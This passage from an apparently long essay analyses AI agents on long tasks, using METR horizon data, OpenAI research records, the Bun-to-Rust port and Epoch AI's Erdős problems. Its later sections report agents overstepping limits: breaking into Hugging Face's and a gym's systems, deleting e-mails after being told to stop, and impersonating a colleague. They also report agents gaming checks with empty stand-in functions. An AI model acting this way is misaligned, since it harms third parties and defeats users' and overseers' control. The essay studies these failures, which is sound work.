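and halves each time the task gets longer by h. This is the earlier calculation for a chain of independent steps, with minutes in place of steps. Setting p to 0.8 gives t = h × log₂(1/0.8), or about 0.32h. The model therefore predicts that every agent's 80% horizon is about a third of its 50% horizon.

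METR's published pairs do not fit. The figures for o3 and GPT-5 come from *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a forum thread that quotes METR's report on GPT-5. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The last row gives METR's estimates from February 2026, before METR lowered its estimate of the 50% horizon to about 12 hours.

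| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted | 80% horizon reported | Reported ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 30 min | 20 min | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 25 min | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 33 min | 27 min | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 h 30 min | 4 h 40 min | 1 h 3 min | 0.07 |

Even if the true 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 is only five hours, the bottom of METR's interval, its ratio would be 0.21. A newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, comes closer to the 0.32 that a constant failure rate implies. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Ramez Naam puts its 80% horizon on METR's chart at four hours. With a constant failure rate, its 50% horizon would be about 12 hours, but METR's estimate is at least 16. The rows mix two versions of the task suite, so the steady fall in the ratio may not be a real trend, but it is harder to dismiss the fact that all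 the ratios are below 0.32.

A mixture of easy and difficult tasks, which also makes the formula for independent steps inaccurate, would produce this pattern. Suppose an agent's chance of success halves with every hour of task length on half of its tasks, and with every 16 hours on the rest. Each group has a constant failure rate, but the combined set has a 50% horizon of about three hours and an 80% horizon of 40 minutes, a ratio of 0.22. Ord's model could therefore fit each group without fitting the whole suite.

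METR's short tasks cannot stand in for the subtasks an agent creates while working on a long one. Opus 4.5 completes 80% of tasks that take about 27 minutes and about half of those that take nearly five hours. If each five-hour task were a chain of eleven independent 27-minute tasks, the model would complete only about 9% of them. Its failures on short tasks are probably concentrated in tasks it finds unusually hard, and a chain of average short tasks does not represent a real long task.

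### OpenAI's records of its own research work

Since September 2026, OpenAI has published figures on tasks that its researchers give to coding agents. For *Research acceleration* (2026), another agent read the records of the coding sessions, estimated how long each task would have taken a person, and judged whether the coding agent had succeeded. The company left out sessions whose outcome was unclear. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over half of the successful tasks estimated at four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

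OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a November update subtitled "The jagged frontier", estimates how often agents finish tasks on their own:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The kind of work mattered at least as much as its length. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports a broader breakdown, with success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. The agents were weak at research judgment and experiment planning. Some assignments that looked finished contained mistakes that people had to work hard to correct.

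Monitoring a run for four hours may consist mostly of waiting and repeating the same check, so it needs a much smaller goal tree than four hours of programming. OpenAI's September figures also suggest that the company leaves little high-level planning to agents. Such planning made up a minimal fraction of the text the agents produced, and people still set the research priorities.

The data come from real work, but nobody assigned the tasks at random. Researchers presumably hand over the long tasks they expect an agent to manage, which would inflate the success rate on long tasks. They may also give agents vague requests that no test suite would include, which would lower it. OpenAI used its own classifier to determine both how long a task was and whether the agent had succeeded.

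### Naam's objection and the best reply

In his November essay, Naam argues that charts like METR's badly overstate what agents can do at work. He estimates that the 80% horizon, the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time, is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous requests, unsolvable tasks and faulty tools. He extends METR's trend to the newest models using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. A five-point gain on the index has roughly corresponded to a doubling of the 80% horizon. The resulting horizons are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. He also says that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict.

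Naam points out that the definition of human time explains some of the discrepancy. METR's times are for a generally skilled programmer, and a specialist who knows the field may be up to ten times faster. A task that METR counts as ten hours could take one hour for the OpenAI researcher who would otherwise do it. If the specialist is ten times faster, the gaps shrink to about 3 and 4.

The claim of slow growth depends heavily on the 80% threshold. METR's formula gives a rough idea of this if the curve passes through OpenAI's two published success rates for each month, with three and six hours standing for the two ranges:

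| Month | Estimated 50% horizon | Estimated 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 54 min | 13 min |
| October 2026 | 2 h 21 min | 17 min |

The 50% horizon grows by a factor of 2.6 in seven months, doubling about every five months, while the 80% horizon grows by only 30%. These numbers are very rough because each curve is drawn through only two points and the 80% estimates lie far outside the range of those points. But they show how Naam can be right that reliable autonomy is improving slowly while agents get much better at long tasks.

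Failures unrelated to task length would have this effect. If 15% of sessions fail because of a vague request or a broken tool, the agent has to succeed in 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. It succeeds that often only on very short tasks, and a better model may not help much with vague requests or broken tools. Naam's adjustment is meant to remove such cases, but it is uncertain how many there are.

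Naam's argument still holds as a warning about unsupervised work. For someone who wants to leave an agent alone and rely on the result, the 80% figure is more relevant than the 50% figure, and even 80% may be too low. The argument is weaker as evidence that AI is doing little to speed up research. From August to October 2026, METR examined internal data at Anthropic. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that the company was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and attributed most of the speedup to AI use. Staff told METR that agents mostly assisted them and rarely made fully autonomous contributions. METR called the estimate very uncertain, and Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

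### Where long runs break

Success rates do not show what went wrong in a failed run. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) analyzed more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 variants and Claude models on web, operating-system, database and robot tasks. It defined a task's length as the smallest number of actions that could complete it. Buying headphones under $200, for example, has a length of eight, even if an agent takes 50 actions because it keeps repeating a failed step. The researchers lengthened tasks by inserting steps that an agent could not skip or by joining several tasks together.

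A language model sorted the failures into seven classes. In the rainfall task, they might look like this:

| Class | Example |
|---|---|
| Environment | The download fails, but the agent continues as if it had the file |
| Instruction | The agent misunderstands which years the user wants |
| False assumption | The agent takes inches for millimetres |
| Planning error | The agent tries to run the converter before installing its library |
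| History error accumulation | A wrong total for one year carries over into every later figure |
| Memory limitation | The agent can no longer find the name of the file format |
| Catastrophic forgetting | The agent forgets that it must not change the shared library |

As tasks got longer, planning errors and memory problems became the most common types of failure. A run can belong to several classes, so a planning error may not be the only reason it failed. For example, an agent that installs a library for the whole machine may have planned badly because it forgot a restriction. On a sample of 40 runs, the language model's labels agreed with human labels at 0.84, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The human annotators agreed less with each other, at 0.61.

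Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had Claude read 95 failed runs by six multi-agent systems to find the first mistake that led to each failure. This mistake typically came 18% of the way through the run, long before the failure became visible. It occurred during planning in 24 runs (25%), while carrying out an action in 34 (36%), and while setting up the task in 13 (14%). In most of the others, an agent first went wrong by misreading a result or checking it badly.

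A quarter of the failures began in the planning phase, but in 56 of the 95 runs the fault lay in a plan or policy that the agent would have repeated after returning to an earlier state. Restoring that state would have been enough in only 35 runs. Backing up and trying again after an obstacle therefore helps little if the agent pursues the same bad subgoal.

In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the agents' false belief before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. But the researchers examined only failed runs. Agents might also have ignored contradictions in successful runs, so the figures do not show how much better agents would do if they acted on every one.

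Many of the runs were also rather short, with a median of 33 steps in one group and 9 in another, and the researchers left out the longest records. Some failures had causes other than the agents' reasoning. Of the 58 runs by one system in the original collection, 26 stopped when a content filter cut off the coordinating agent, and the harness then submitted an answer that no agent had written.

In one case from the paper, an agent's own subgoal derailed a task. The agent, working in a simulated company, had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a code repository, then copy it and start a server. It was logged into the company chat as an administrator. Instead of looking for Turner in the directory, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to someone else. It spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. It never copied the repository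 or changed the account name back.

### What a time horizon leaves out about subgoals

Completing a long task usually requires some decomposition, so a rising time horizon is indirect evidence that agents are getting better at decomposition. But the test records only whether the agent succeeded. A task that takes a person four hours counts as four hours whether it consists of forty simple steps in a row or a chain of nested problems, each discovered only while solving the one before. The task's length also doesn't reflect how many subgoals the agent added or whether it needed them.

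*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, leaves open how much of an agent's ability to handle long tasks comes from the model and how much from the harness. It repeatedly found that the same model could complete longer tasks with a better harness. If the harness keeps the to-do list and returns the agent to the parent task, a longer horizon may reflect better bookkeeping rather than better judgment about which subtasks to create.

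Test suites also define success in advance. Lee notes that METR's tasks are well defined and self-contained, while at work it is sometimes unclear what needs doing, and the goal may change along the way. An agent pursuing a fixed goal in a test rarely has to decide that the goal needs changing, or that it should stop and ask.

A time horizon is even less informative about scope. Suppose the colleague had answered the agent posing as Alex Turner, and the agent had then copied the repository and started the server. A test that checked only for the copied repository and the running server would have counted the run as a success, even though the agent had renamed an account without permission.

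## Case reports of long projects and of subgoals beyond the task

Test suites rarely include projects that take an agent several days, because someone has to judge every result. Case reports cover some of these projects, as well as runs in which an agent did something its user had not allowed. They can also record who set the goal, who split it into subgoals, what checked the results and where people stepped in.

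### The port of Bun to Rust

Bun is a widely used program for running and packaging JavaScript code. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers must release memory themselves, and mistakes in doing so kept causing crashes and memory leaks. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he had Claude translate all 535,496 lines into Rust, whose compiler catches many such mistakes. Anthropic bought Bun in 2025, and Sumner used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for much of the work.

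Sumner set the goal and wrote the upper levels of the goal tree. He decided to translate everything at once and keep the structure of the original program. He spent about three hours with Claude on a translation guide, tried the procedure on three files, and then ran it on all 1,448. Over 11 days he used about 50 workflows, each covering one stage, such as translating the files, removing compiler errors or passing the tests. In a typical workflow, one agent did a piece of work, two others checked it for mistakes, and a fourth applied the corrections. At the peak, about 64 agents worked at once.

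Most of the subtasks at the lowest level of the tree came from the compiler and the tests. When the agents untangled circular dependencies in the program, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which the workflow divided among the agents. In the rainfall task, the converter's error message led to a new subtask in the same way. The agents could rerun the checks to see whether fewer errors and failing tests remained. Within two days of the first full test run, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23.

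The verifier was Bun's existing test suite, which makes more than a million checks. It is written in TypeScript, so it works whichever language Bun itself uses. Sumner merged the new version on 14 May, after every test had passed on all six platforms and he had confirmed that the tests were really running.

Sumner stepped in often. For most of the 11 days, he read the agents' output and had Claude change the workflows when something went wrong. Two minutes into the main run, agents that shared a copy of the code began to interfere with each other's changes, so he banned the commands responsible. Later, when he asked for all parts of the program to compile, agents replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins, which compiled but left the functions untranslated. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that took a paragraph to justify, and the problem stopped within hours.

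The tests also missed some mistakes. Sumner lists 19 known regressions, all since fixed. In one, the agents left a temporary value in the new code and recorded the unfinished subgoal only in a comment that a later phase would supply the right value. Nothing made them return to it, and the temporary value was still there after the merge. It cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and real projects reached that limit.

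The port cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year. Some outside evidence indicates that the port works. The developer Simon Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust files and the number of a Bun version not yet officially released inside his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. This confirms that Anthropic was using the port in a real product, but the account of how much the agents did on their own comes from Sumner.

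### Two research questions without a reliable verifier

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other was about how to detect when the data given to a model for tables had changed in character. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for its own model calls, computing time for experiments, and access to the web. An author of each original paper graded the agent's paper like a conference submission. On a scale from 1 to 6, the papers scored 2 and 1, both clear rejections.

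The original authors set the questions, and the agents chose their own subgoals. People stepped in three times, to fix a bug in the harness, extend the deadline by 24 hours and ask for a more readable version. They did not suggest research ideas. The agents handled the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing rented machines that kept crashing.

They were much worse at deciding what to investigate. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent tried six approaches, rejected all of them within 14 hours based on small tests, and kept to that conclusion for the rest of the run. It then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this inference "a huge leap".

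Other AI models reviewed the agents' drafts. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds, and it raised many of the objections the human graders later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. They also gave too much weight to a more lenient outside review tool. The reviews listed serious problems alongside minor ones, so the agents treated them as equally important. Since both papers were poor, the experiment cannot show whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one.

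Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex harness and saw most of the same failures. The agents misjudged their budgets. Both Claude runs left more than half of their money unspent, while the GPT run spent all of its money in just over two days, leaving little for testing its best idea on a larger scale.

### Open mathematical problems with a fixed budget

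The research organisation Epoch AI gave agents open-ended problems with a far stricter verifier. Its *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents 68 unsolved problems connected with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose them for their difficulty and interest. An agent must prove or disprove each statement in Lean, so a program can check the result.

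Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives each model one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. The agent has a to-do list, can start sub-agents and can check how much of its budget remains. It chooses its own subgoals and works until the checker accepts a proof or it reaches a limit.

Epoch AI tested five models in 340 attempts. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, one for $218 and one for $247. The other 338 attempts ended because the budget ran out.

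Astra solved three more problems in additional attempts with larger budgets and other changes to the agent. The four successful attempts cost between $363 and $1,384, so the standard limit would have cut off all of them. As the theory of undecidable planning problems would suggest, a fixed budget can stop a search that would have succeeded. But raising the limit also means spending more on failed attempts. All the attempts with Astra cost over $220,000 in total, and the successful ones cost less than $5,400 of that. Another 172 attempts on most of the remaining problems produced no solution.

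A problem could be solvable even if an attempt at it ran out of money. By 29 October, mathematicians and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, and many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release of over 700 proofs. Astra had not solved 12 of those 17 in the attempts Epoch AI reported in September.

Using the verifier also adds work. For an earlier Erdős problem, an OpenAI model produced an 18-page proof in ordinary mathematical language, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result that the proof relied on. An agent could find the right mathematical idea and still fail because it lacked the resources to complete the subtasks needed to formalise it.

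### Whether success follows the verifier

| | Bun port | Research questions | Erdős problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the goal | Sumner | Authors of the original papers | Bloom and Epoch AI |
| Who made the subgoals | Sumner at the top, then agents, the compiler and tests | Agents | Agents |
| Verifier | A large test suite | Reviews by AI models | A proof checker |
| Where people stepped in | Throughout | Three times, for technical or practical reasons | Not during an attempt |
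| Result | All tests passed; 19 known regressions | Two rejected papers | 2 of 340 standard attempts succeeded |

A reliable verifier was not enough, since the Erdős problems had the strictest one and nearly every attempt failed. The cases fit the weaker claim that agents need a good verifier to finish a long project without close supervision, but they do not prove it, because the Bun port had other advantages besides its test suite. An engineer watched the agents, and the budget was 55 times as large as a research run's. The agents also had a working program that showed what each translated file should do, while the researchers had to find an answer that nobody had given them.

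The type of feedback also differs. Bun's tests showed how many files still failed, so the agents could see their progress. Lean can check each step of a proof, but not whether a correct intermediate result will help solve the problem. The AI reviewers described the papers as weak but did not suggest a better direction. A verifier therefore helps most with choosing subgoals if it measures partial progress.

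Kirgis and colleagues offer another comparison, an earlier project in which a similar agent built and published an iPhone app on its own. The result fits the idea that agents do better when they can test their work, but an app also requires less originality than a research paper. A more controlled experiment would give two groups of agents the same translation project and let only one group run the tests before the end.

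### What a handful of selected cases can show

The Bun port shows that agents can complete a project of this size under close supervision, but not how often they would. If twenty companies had tried something similar and only the one that succeeded had published, readers would see the same report. Sumner also discloses that he works for the company that sells the model.

Kirgis and colleagues chose their questions in advance and published two failures, which avoids the problem of reporting only successes. But with only two questions, agents that could answer half of all such questions would still fail both a quarter of the time. The graders also knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Several members of the core team were known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control, so the team published the reviews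 and most of the other records to let readers check its interpretation.

Epoch AI's test gives the best estimate of a success rate because it reports every standard attempt on a fixed list. Adamczewski and Bloom point out in *FrontierMath Erdős* that earlier demonstrations of AI systems solving open problems did not amount to a systematic study. The 3% rate still applies only to a particular list, harness and budget, and the three extra solutions show how much it can depend on the harness and budget.

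### Impossible tasks and the incident of July 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks pursued subgoals that took them into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

Many of the tasks had no solution that followed the instructions. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the agents' records at OpenAI's offices and found that many of the agents involved had impossible tasks, which OpenAI had not intended. Many of these agents were already very confident that their task was impossible. An essay in Social Europe puts the share of impossible tasks at about 30 to 40 percent, but this figure is less certain than the general finding because it comes from a commentary on the incident.

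An agent that stops only when it succeeds will never stop on an impossible task unless something else ends the run. If no combination of permitted actions reaches the goal, every plan that reaches it includes an action that is not permitted. The longer the agent searches, the more permitted options it rules out. If it judges plans only by whether they work, it will either keep searching or choose one that exceeds its authority.

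The cases in this section and the older planning experiments show several ways in which agents respond when they cannot find a solution:

| Response | Example |
|---|---|
| Keep working until the budget runs out | The 338 failed attempts on Erdős problems |
| Settle for a different goal | The agent that failed to build a detector and argued that none could exist |
| Satisfy the check without doing the work | The Bun agents that replaced functions with empty stand-ins |
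| Use means that nobody authorised | The OpenAI agents in July |
| Give up | The Unix softbot, once it knew that it had nothing left to find out |

Some of these tasks were possible, but an agent that has run out of ideas may be unable to tell whether its task is. The last response is often the most useful, yet neither of the two tests of long projects allowed it. Kirgis and colleagues required their agents to write a paper, and note that this may have pushed one agent towards its negative result. Epoch AI's agents had to continue until they found a proof or reached a limit.

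Scoring can discourage an agent from giving up. Suppose success earns 1 point, every other result earns 0, and effort isn't penalized. Continuing is then never worse than stopping, however small the chance of success. Now suppose a correct report that the task is impossible earns 0.5 points. An agent that is 90% sure its task is impossible can expect 0.45 points from reporting this. If it would solve half of the tasks that are possible, it can expect only 0.05 points from continuing, so it should stop.

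This solves only part of the problem. If an unauthorised method had a 60% chance of earning the full point, it would still score higher on average than an honest report. An agent therefore needs a limit on the means it may use as well as a reason to stop. To score the reports correctly, the designers would also have to know which tasks are impossible.

### Keeping the task while exceeding its authority

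An agent can lose its original task, or it can keep the task and use means that its user never allowed. In the rainfall example, these failures can occur separately or together:

| | Within the agent's authority | Beyond the agent's authority |
|---|---|---|
| Still serves the chart | Installs the library in a separate folder | Replaces the library for the whole machine |
| No longer serves the chart | Keeps reading about the history of weather loggers | Forgets the chart and starts updating other people's programs |

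Reminding an agent of its original request helps only when it has lost track of the task. *When One Task Becomes Another* (Soto, 2026) discusses agents that keep a legitimate goal but use workarounds that exceed their authority. Soto proposes that the system around the agent should decide whether the new action is allowed whenever the task changes in an important way.

The two failures need separate checks because a subgoal can help with the user's task without being something the user has authorized. If the library helps to run the converter and the converter helps to make the chart, then the library helps to make the chart. But a user who asks for a chart has not agreed to every step that would help, just as a homeowner who hires a builder to mend a roof has not given the builder permission to take the neighbour's ladder.

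Agents sometimes exceed their authority because nobody has stated the limit. According to the news agency Anadolu, an Australian man reportedly asked an agent to get him into a full Pilates class. The agent broke into the gym's booking system and cancelled another customer's reservation to move him up the waiting list. The man presumably never thought to forbid this, and a user cannot list every unacceptable method in advance.

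In another case, an agent may have lost a limit its user had set. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) reports that Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked an agent to suggest e-mails for deletion but to wait for her approval. This had worked for weeks with a test inbox. With her much larger real inbox, the agent started deleting messages and continued after she told it to stop. The system had apparently lost the rule when it condensed the e-mails to fit the context window. The agent later claimed to remember the rule, but Yue had just repeated it in her question, so the reply is weak evidence of whether the rule was in the context earlier.

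Wijk and colleagues found that the agents in July recognised the activity as outside the scope of their task and took part anyway. A clearer instruction might have helped in the gym case, and keeping the rule in the context might have helped Yue, but an agent that knows about a limit and ignores it needs a barrier it cannot override.

Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, sees a further problem with approving individual actions. Users authorise a task, the software checks single operations, and the harm may become visible only in the overall result. A log could therefore contain 47 approvals without showing that anyone had agreed to their combined result. Deleting a cloud environment, for example, can be routine or disastrous depending on the situation. In one of Huang's examples, Amazon engineers let a coding tool help with their work, and it decided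 to delete and recreate such an environment, causing a 13-hour outage.

Huang's argument is weaker where a single operation breaks a clear rule, as in Yue's inbox. A harness that withheld permission to delete messages would have prevented that damage without any judgment about the overall result. Checks on single operations are useful for actions that are nearly always wrong or hard to undo, but they can miss harm from a combination of ordinary steps.

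It is hard to say how often agents exceed their authority. SmarterArticles reports that researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon University found agents doing so in 19.2% of several thousand test runs. This is a secondhand account. Such a rate also depends heavily on the situations researchers choose to test, so it is not an estimate of the rate in everyday use.

### Whose goals these were

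Subgoals are *derived* goals, while an *original* goal is one the agent pursues for its own sake. The essay in Social Europe argues that the July agents had only derived goals. It defines agency as the capacity to originate one's own goals and proposes testing for it by asking whether a system can refuse a task because of its own values or interests.

The best argument for this view is that the assigned task explains so much of what the agents did. They went to great lengths to complete senseless tasks, whereas a being with its own goals would have questioned the tasks or tried to escape for its own benefit. People also follow absurd orders, but the essay answers that they have to overcome their own judgment or discomfort to do so, while the agents had nothing comparable to overcome. Responsibility therefore lies with the people who set the goals and ran the systems, and calling the agents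 independent could help those people avoid it.

A minority of the agents refused to take part and called the activity unethical, which complicates this argument. The essay treats the refusals as random variation, because the same models refused in some runs and joined in others. That explanation is reasonable, but it means that refusal alone is not the test of agency after all, because the refusal must also come from a stable principle.

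Other agents ended their own runs to get information for the rest. Doing so meant giving up their assigned tasks, so they cannot have been serving only those tasks. The essay's answer is that OpenAI had trained the models to coordinate and help one another. This supports the claim that the aim came from people, but through training rather than the assignment. It may therefore still be true that the agents had no ends of their own, but the claim that they only served their assigned tasks looks too strong.

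On the other side, the security expert Bruce Schneier compares such agents to the genie of folklore, who grants a wish in a way the person did not want. He told Anadolu that the agents are not trying to be malicious and act on the understanding they have. The strongest form of this argument does not depend on whether an agent has ends of its own, since the gym customer lost a reservation either way. A user who approves a goal can be as surprised by a subgoal derived from it as by a goal the agent originated, and each new obstacle can lead to another subgoal. An agent with no ends of its own could therefore still extend its goal tree far beyond what anyone intended.

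Social Europe agrees that such systems are dangerous, so the two sides disagree less about the risk than about what the incident implies about the nature of AI. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, takes a position between them. He regards these cases as systems pursuing a goal in an unintended way, but warns against calling every one "rogue AI". He also suspects companies of exaggerating what their systems can do. Schneier replies that similar behaviour has since appeared in other organisations' tests, which makes it harder to dismiss the July incident as publicity.

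Where a subgoal comes from still matters for preventing others like it. If it comes from the assigned task, correcting or withdrawing the task should remove the reason for it, but an inclination to help other agents that was learned in training may persist under a different task. Researchers could test this by changing or cancelling an agent's assignment halfway through a run in a closed environment and recording which subgoals it still pursues.
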